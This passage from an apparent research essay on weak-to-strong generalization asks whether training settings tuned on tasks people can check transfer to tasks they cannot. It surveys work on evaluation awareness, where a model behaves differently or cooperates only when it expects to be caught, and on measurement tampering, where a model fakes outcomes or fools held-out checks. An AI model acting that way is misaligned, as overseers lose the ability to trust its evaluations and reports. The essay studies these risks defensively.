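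Settings probably transfer better between tasks in plain weak-to-strong fine-tuning than they did in the Atari experiments. An Atari agent's training data change as its behavior changes, and it learns partly from its own estimates of future reward. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest that the resulting instability may explain why the best settings vary so much. In plain weak-to-strong fine-tuning, the examples and labels stay fixed. But with the confidence term, the student also learns from its own predictions, so an unsuitable weight on that term could similarly reinforce early mistakes.

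When the proxy tasks have more data than the target task, a weak-to-strong team can tune on random subsets that match the target's size, such as 2,000 examples out of 20,000. Rainbow's failure on the smaller benchmark suggests that this is worth doing, especially for choosing when to stop training.

In Colored MNIST, a feature that predicted the right answer in one domain predicted the wrong answer in another. This danger is harder to avoid. A high confidence weight carries a similar risk, because it helps only where the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. If that holds on every proxy task but not on the target task, the leave-one-task-out estimate of the loss will be small and won't reveal the problem.

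None of these studies deliberately trained models on a weaker model's mistakes, so their results are a much better guide to ordinary settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, than to the confidence weight and the filtering threshold.

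## Does the protocol resemble supervising a superhuman model?

The protocol resembles supervising a superhuman model in one important respect. Supervisors will still be able to check such a model's work on some tasks, for example when a program comes with thorough tests or a forecast event has since happened. On other tasks, they will have only their own unreliable judgment. If they need a confidence weight for a task they cannot check, the sensible choice is the weight that worked best on tasks they could check. The protocol follows the same procedure by tuning the weight on labeled proxy tasks and then applying it to held-out tasks.

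The protocol requires only the chosen setting to carry over from the proxy tasks to the target task, because a new student trains on the target task's own weak labels. Picking one of ten candidate settings conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about the proxy tasks, which leaves little room for overfitting to them.

The resemblance is weaker in how tasks are divided into proxies and targets. Researchers choose the division in an experiment, but for a real supervisor it depends on what people can check.

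### Checkable tasks are not a random sample

Tasks that people can check are often easier than tasks they can't. People may also have studied them for longer, and the answers may be widely available online. Any of these differences could change which settings work best. If researchers split a collection of benchmarks at random, both groups come from the same pool, as the earlier bound on selection error assumes, so the experiment can't test what happens when the two groups come from different pools.

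The following numbers are invented. A team has eight tasks, and the supervisor is less accurate on the harder ones. A high confidence weight helps most where the supervisor is poor. The last two columns show performance gap recovered (PGR).

| Task | Supervisor's accuracy | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 85% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 80% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| D | 75% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
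| E | 70% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| F | 65% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| G | 60% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| H | 55% | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Suppose a random split makes A, D, E and H the proxy tasks. The higher weight has the better mean on them (0.45 against 0.40), and its transfer loss on the other four tasks averages 0.075. Now suppose people can check only the four easiest tasks, A to D. The lower weight does much better on these, but its transfer loss on E to H averages 0.275. Leave-one-task-out would have forecast a loss of zero, because the lower weight is the best choice on each of the four easy tasks.

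How much difficulty matters in practice is less clear, because the available experiments carry over a trained model and not a setting. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ran the most fine-grained of these. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the published results of more than 4,000 language models per benchmark, using a formula from educational testing:

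$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance. The team sorted each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on correct answers from one group, and tested them on the other nine.

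Training helped most on groups similar in difficulty to the training data. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and when the gap was large, the model sometimes did worse than before training. The exceptions were a set of science questions, where almost nothing carried over, and grade-school math, where Qwen models improved across a moderate range of difficulty and Llama models mostly did not. Kordi and colleagues note that earlier work by Hase and colleagues found easy training data to be nearly as good as hard data for hard questions. They suggest that the earlier studies used only two or three levels of difficulty and relied on human ideas of what is hard.

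Similarly, in chess, Burns and colleagues found that training on easy puzzles helped models with moderately harder puzzles but not with the hardest ones. When the training puzzles were rated at most 900 or 1,200 on the Elo scale, which is based on how often people solve each puzzle, models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. A moderate gap in difficulty may therefore be harmless, unlike a large one.

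People and models also find different things hard. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one math benchmark and −0.08 on another. This is partly good news, since a task that people can't check isn't necessarily unusually hard for the student. But if the supervisors are people, they will make more errors on tasks that people find hard. The difference in ability between supervisor and student would then be larger on the target tasks than on the proxies, and that difference seems to determine the best confidence weight.

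Benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. Wen and colleagues tried to remove them, for example by balancing right and wrong programs at each difficulty level. Their Claude agents still found that the most common answer to a math problem was often correct. The agents also grouped programs by the model that wrote them and found that some groups contained more correct programs than others. A setting that looks good because it helps a student exploit such a pattern will lose its advantage on a task without the pattern.

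### Three properties that benchmarks have and real tasks may lack

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct test of whether benchmark results are too optimistic. The researchers studied methods for getting true answers out of a language model on tasks that people can't label. Some methods use no labels, and others train on an easy labeled task in the hope that the result carries over to a hard one. They argue that the usual benchmarks make both kinds of method look good because truth is the most prominent feature of the data, the classes are balanced, and the model can answer every question. They built datasets that lack each of these properties and ran the methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

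**Truth may not be the most prominent feature.** One dataset used grade-school math problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers added a line to each prompt in which a professor endorsed one of the two, chosen at random, so the endorsement carried no information. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the added feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of grammatical tense. The drop in accuracy seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model.

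The results were worse on real political statements, which had labels for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about factual correctness, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exception was a group of methods that combine many probes. The methods failed similarly on online comments. With a prompt about whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from all but one method matched the comment's toxicity about as closely as its explicitness, or more closely.

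**The classes may be unbalanced.** A supervisor looking for malicious code will mostly have examples of harmless code. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware, and made the training set 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe examples, the only method to exceed an AUC of 0.75 was a probe trained on an easy labeled task, judging whether one number is larger than another. This probe, which doesn't use the unbalanced training set, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, where training on balanced data could reach 0.75.

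Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On the math problems, two unsupervised probing methods did much worse when every training example was correct, but to the researchers' surprise, they did as well as usual or better when every example was incorrect. The command data have a separate flaw. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a method could partly separate the two by style. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same team, adds that unsupervised methods did poorly on these data even with balanced classes, partly because of distracting features such as length.

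**Some questions may have no answer the model can give.** For this test, the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions such as views on gun rights. A good method would give extreme scores to the math solutions, because they are right or wrong, and intermediate scores to the opinions. Let *G* be the scores on math, *P* the scores on opinions, and *X* an equal mixture of the two. The measure was

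$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(X)}.$$

Relative confidence approaches 100% if only the math scores vary and is 50% if both sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods ranked math solutions well, with an AUC above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the two sets have the same average score, a value below 60% means that the math scores are spread at most 22% more widely than the opinion scores. Some methods failed in a different way, by learning to tell math from politics, and another marked all the liberal opinions as correct.

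Combining several probes, or adding an easy labeled task to an unsupervised method, sometimes helped but was not reliable.

Canavan and colleagues used a small version of the protocol when they chose the probe layer. They picked the layer that worked best for one probing method on the unmodified math problems, then used it for the modified datasets as well. Some of the drop could therefore be transfer loss, since another layer might have worked better on the harder data. Transfer loss can't explain the whole drop, because the methods that only prompt the model don't use a probe layer and also got worse. The results also slightly overstate how well the fully unsupervised probes work without labels, because the researchers used ground truth to decide which end of the scale meant "true".

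Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, so the size of these drops is weak evidence of how far PGR would fall. But they point out that the confidence losses used in weak-to-strong training resemble the techniques they tested. If the student favors the professor's opinion or the politically congenial answer, a high weight on the confidence term will strengthen that preference. The term also pushes the student toward a firm yes or no on questions that have no yes-or-no answer. A team that tuned the weight on ordinary benchmarks would see neither problem, and without ground truth for the real task, it might not notice the failure afterwards.

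### Imitation and leaked answers

Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may be easier than supervising a superhuman model, partly because future models may copy their human supervisors' mistakes much more easily. A model trained on human writing learns to predict what people think and say, including what they get wrong. The students in the experiments had no comparable training on a smaller model's answers, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

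The earlier test in which each prompt stated the supervisor's answer shows how bad this could be. Plain fine-tuning had an average PGR of only 0.002. Adding the confidence term helped on several tasks but barely raised the average.

This case is extreme, since a real student would have to work out what its supervisor thinks. But it shows that a setting that works very well on ordinary tasks can become nearly worthless when imitation gets easier. Transfer loss might not reveal this. If every candidate weight scores close to zero on the target, the frozen weight scores almost as well as the best one, so transfer loss is small even though the student has learned almost nothing beyond its supervisor's answers.

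Imitation also affects how people should label proxy tasks. If they use every check they have, the labels will be nearly perfect. A student that predicts what people would say will then score as well as one that gives its own best answer, and all the settings will look safe. To avoid this, people have to label the proxy tasks without their usual checks and use the checks only for scoring. Even then, the mistakes people make by working quickly on an easy task may differ from those they make by thinking hard about a task that is beyond them.

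The other reason is what Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining data probably included simple science questions much like those in the tests, along with people's answers. A superhuman model might have learned skills that no text demonstrates, and these may be harder to bring out.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested whether weak-to-strong training depends on such leakage by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise image models that had learned from pictures without any labels.

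| Student | Supervisor | Student on weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students clearly beat their supervisor, so weak-to-strong training can work without leaked answers. The experiment is less informative about training settings. Burns and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of each frozen model, and they didn't explain why they made 20 passes through the data for one student and 5 for the other.

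Leakage could bias the choice of settings toward trusting the student. On a task whose answers the student has more or less read, it will usually be right when it disagrees with its supervisor, so a high confidence weight will work well. The same weight could be too high for a task where the student's knowledge is less accessible. Burns and colleagues also suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, comparing the two on familiar proxy tasks would favor the wrong method.

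### Can a model tell which tasks people can check?

A choice made on proxy tasks is only useful if the model behaves similarly on the target tasks. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal account of how this can fail. A model can act differently under evaluation whenever something in its input is correlated with being evaluated. A systematic difference in topic or prompt structure is enough, even if the model isn't certain it is being evaluated. The change in behavior may be accidental, as when a model has overfitted to the style of test questions, or strategic, as when it pursues different aims under evaluation, and the model's behavior during the evaluation looks the same in both cases.

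There is good evidence that models can often recognize tests. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a study in which leading models distinguished evaluation transcripts from real use more often than chance, though the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared 200 evaluation prompts with 200 prompts from real conversations and found that a linear classifier could separate them from the models' internal activations. Real users write differently from people who design tests, so this separation may partly reflect style.

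It is less certain whether models act on the difference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, but Knecht and colleagues found that a similar intervention had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

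The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) observes that a task can by itself reveal that a model is being tested, for example because it is unusually high-stakes. It argues that this is less worrying if models face the same mix of tasks in real use, because they will be equally suspicious there and the test will remain representative. The protocol can't rely on this argument, because the tasks people can check differ from the tasks they can't.

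Accidental dependence is the more plausible concern for today's experiments. These experiments fine-tune pretrained models on short questions, and Burns and colleagues assume that such models don't have long-term goals that would lead them to deceive their trainers. They say researchers still need to validate this assumption. If it were false, and a model cooperated only where people could catch it, every setting could look good on the proxy tasks and fail on the targets.

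### What happens when similar tasks run out?

Supervisors can reduce most of these differences by choosing proxy tasks that closely resemble the target. In discussions of measurement tampering (explained below), researchers have suggested string theory as a stand-in for theoretical research on AI safety. Both involve long abstract arguments, but string theorists can judge a model's work in their own field. The supervisors would label the work without the string theorists' help, try different settings, and have the string theorists score the results. The supervisors could run these tests on the model they want to supervise, so the settings wouldn't have to carry over from a smaller one.

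The objection is that such domains become scarcer as models improve. A proxy should be about as hard as the target, and once models are capable enough, there may be no similar field where people can reliably judge work that hard. Formal mathematics is an exception, since a computer can check a proof that no person could have found, but few tasks have such a checker. The proposal's supporters accept most of this, and expect the method to remain usable up to moderately superhuman models and become much harder to apply beyond that.

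They also have a partial reply, which is to validate on measurements instead of similar tasks. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which people can't observe an outcome directly but have several imperfect ways to measure it. In one of its datasets, a short program may or may not remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something shiny, whether it contains something hard, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in a printed list of the contents. Tampering means making the measurements indicate the desired outcome when it hasn't occurred, for example by replacing the diamond with a hard rock and altering the printed list.

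Suppose a task has five such measurements. The supervisors could train on four and use the fifth only to compare settings. For example, a model trained with setting X might pass the four training measurements 95% of the time but the fifth only 60% of the time, while with setting Y the figures might be 85% and 84%. The drop under X suggests tampering, so the supervisors would choose Y. They don't need a similar domain, because they compare the settings on the target task itself.

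This works only while the held-out measurement stays independent of training. Using it to choose among a few settings weakens that independence only a little, but using it thousands of times would amount to training on it, and the model could learn to fool it as well. A model might also guess which measurement was held out. The method also needs an outcome that measurements can capture. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* describes the special case where the measurements would be sufficient if nobody tampered with them. Many judgments, such as whether an ethical argument is sound, have no such measurement.

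Roger and colleagues also studied what can happen when people learn from the cases they understand. Each of their datasets has a trusted part, with simple examples and no tampering, and an untrusted part that includes harder examples with tampering. They chose training settings by how well a model predicted the measurements, which requires no ground truth. They used the labels for the untrusted part only to choose which techniques to feature in the main text.

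On a dataset of stories about an AI trying to reach a profit target, probes trained on the simple, trusted cases did worse than guessing on the hard, untrusted ones, with AUCs well below 0.5. They tended to rate fake successes above real ones. Other techniques did better, though none came close to a probe trained on ground truth. A tuned setting can go wrong in fewer ways than a trained probe, but proxy tasks without tampering still wouldn't show whether a method can tell fake successes from real ones.

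### Experiments that would come closer

A team can make an experiment more realistic by dividing its tasks along a line that might separate checkable tasks from uncheckable ones.

| Tune on | Test on | What a large transfer loss would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | Hard questions | The best settings change with difficulty |
| Some subjects and formats | Other subjects and formats | The best settings depend on the domain |
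| Labels with one kind of error | Labels with another kind | The best settings depend on how the supervisor goes wrong |
| Questions that laypeople can check | Questions that only experts can answer | Settings tuned on everyday tasks fail on specialist ones |
| Tasks that one model generation can check | Harder tasks for the next generation | People must tune again at every step |

Several difficulty splits are more useful than one. The team could tune on the easiest three tenths of its questions and measure transfer loss separately on each harder tenth. A steady rise in loss gives some basis for predicting the loss on questions harder than any the team has, but a sudden jump is a warning against extrapolating. The results also depend on how the team ranks the questions. Burns and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge which question in a pair was easier. Its rankings agreed fairly well with human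 ratings on competition math but less well on some language tasks, where it tended to rate longer questions as harder even though the extra context may have helped smaller models.

Changing a task's subject may not be enough to imitate an unfamiliar domain. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) built 69 pairs of training and test conditions to study how oversight carries over to areas where people can't measure success. Models generalized well even across the pairs designed to be extreme, and the final benchmark contains 15 pairs chosen to be diverse and challenging. Changing how a problem is represented can be a harder test. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that models had more trouble with the same kind of problem in a different representation than with harder problems in a familiar one.

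A team could vary the errors by tuning on labels from a real weak model and testing on equally accurate labels whose mistakes follow a different pattern, then swapping the two. It could also add the supervisor's label to the prompts of the target tasks only, to test whether settings chosen where the supervisor is hard to imitate still work where imitation is easy. Burns and colleagues caution that random errors are very unlike a human supervisor's, so they would be a poor choice for the target tasks.

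Having people label the data is the surest way to get human errors. Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise today's strongest models, to see whether the results resemble those with a small model as supervisor. For this protocol, adults without specialist training could label both everyday questions and questions in a specialist field such as medicine. The team would tune on the everyday questions and have doctors score the medical ones. This would test several differences at once, including difficulty and the kinds of mistakes people make, though the student's pretraining data would still include plenty of medical writing.

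If capability grew in small steps, the protocol would only have to work across one step at a time. Burns and colleagues plan to align the first model that can do alignment research and have it help align its successors, rather than have people supervise a vastly superhuman model directly. They assume this first model would be only moderately superhuman, with a gap between supervisor and student of perhaps four orders of magnitude in effective compute. Once people trusted the model, it could help them check tasks they couldn't check before, and those tasks could serve as proxies for the next model.

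A team could try this now with a series of models of increasing size. It would use ground truth to tune the first student, then have each student label the proxy tasks used to tune the next one. Mistakes in those labels could lead to worse settings, which could cause more mistakes. If the team withheld the true labels for every stage until the end, it could then check whether errors had built up and at which step the choices of settings started to go wrong.
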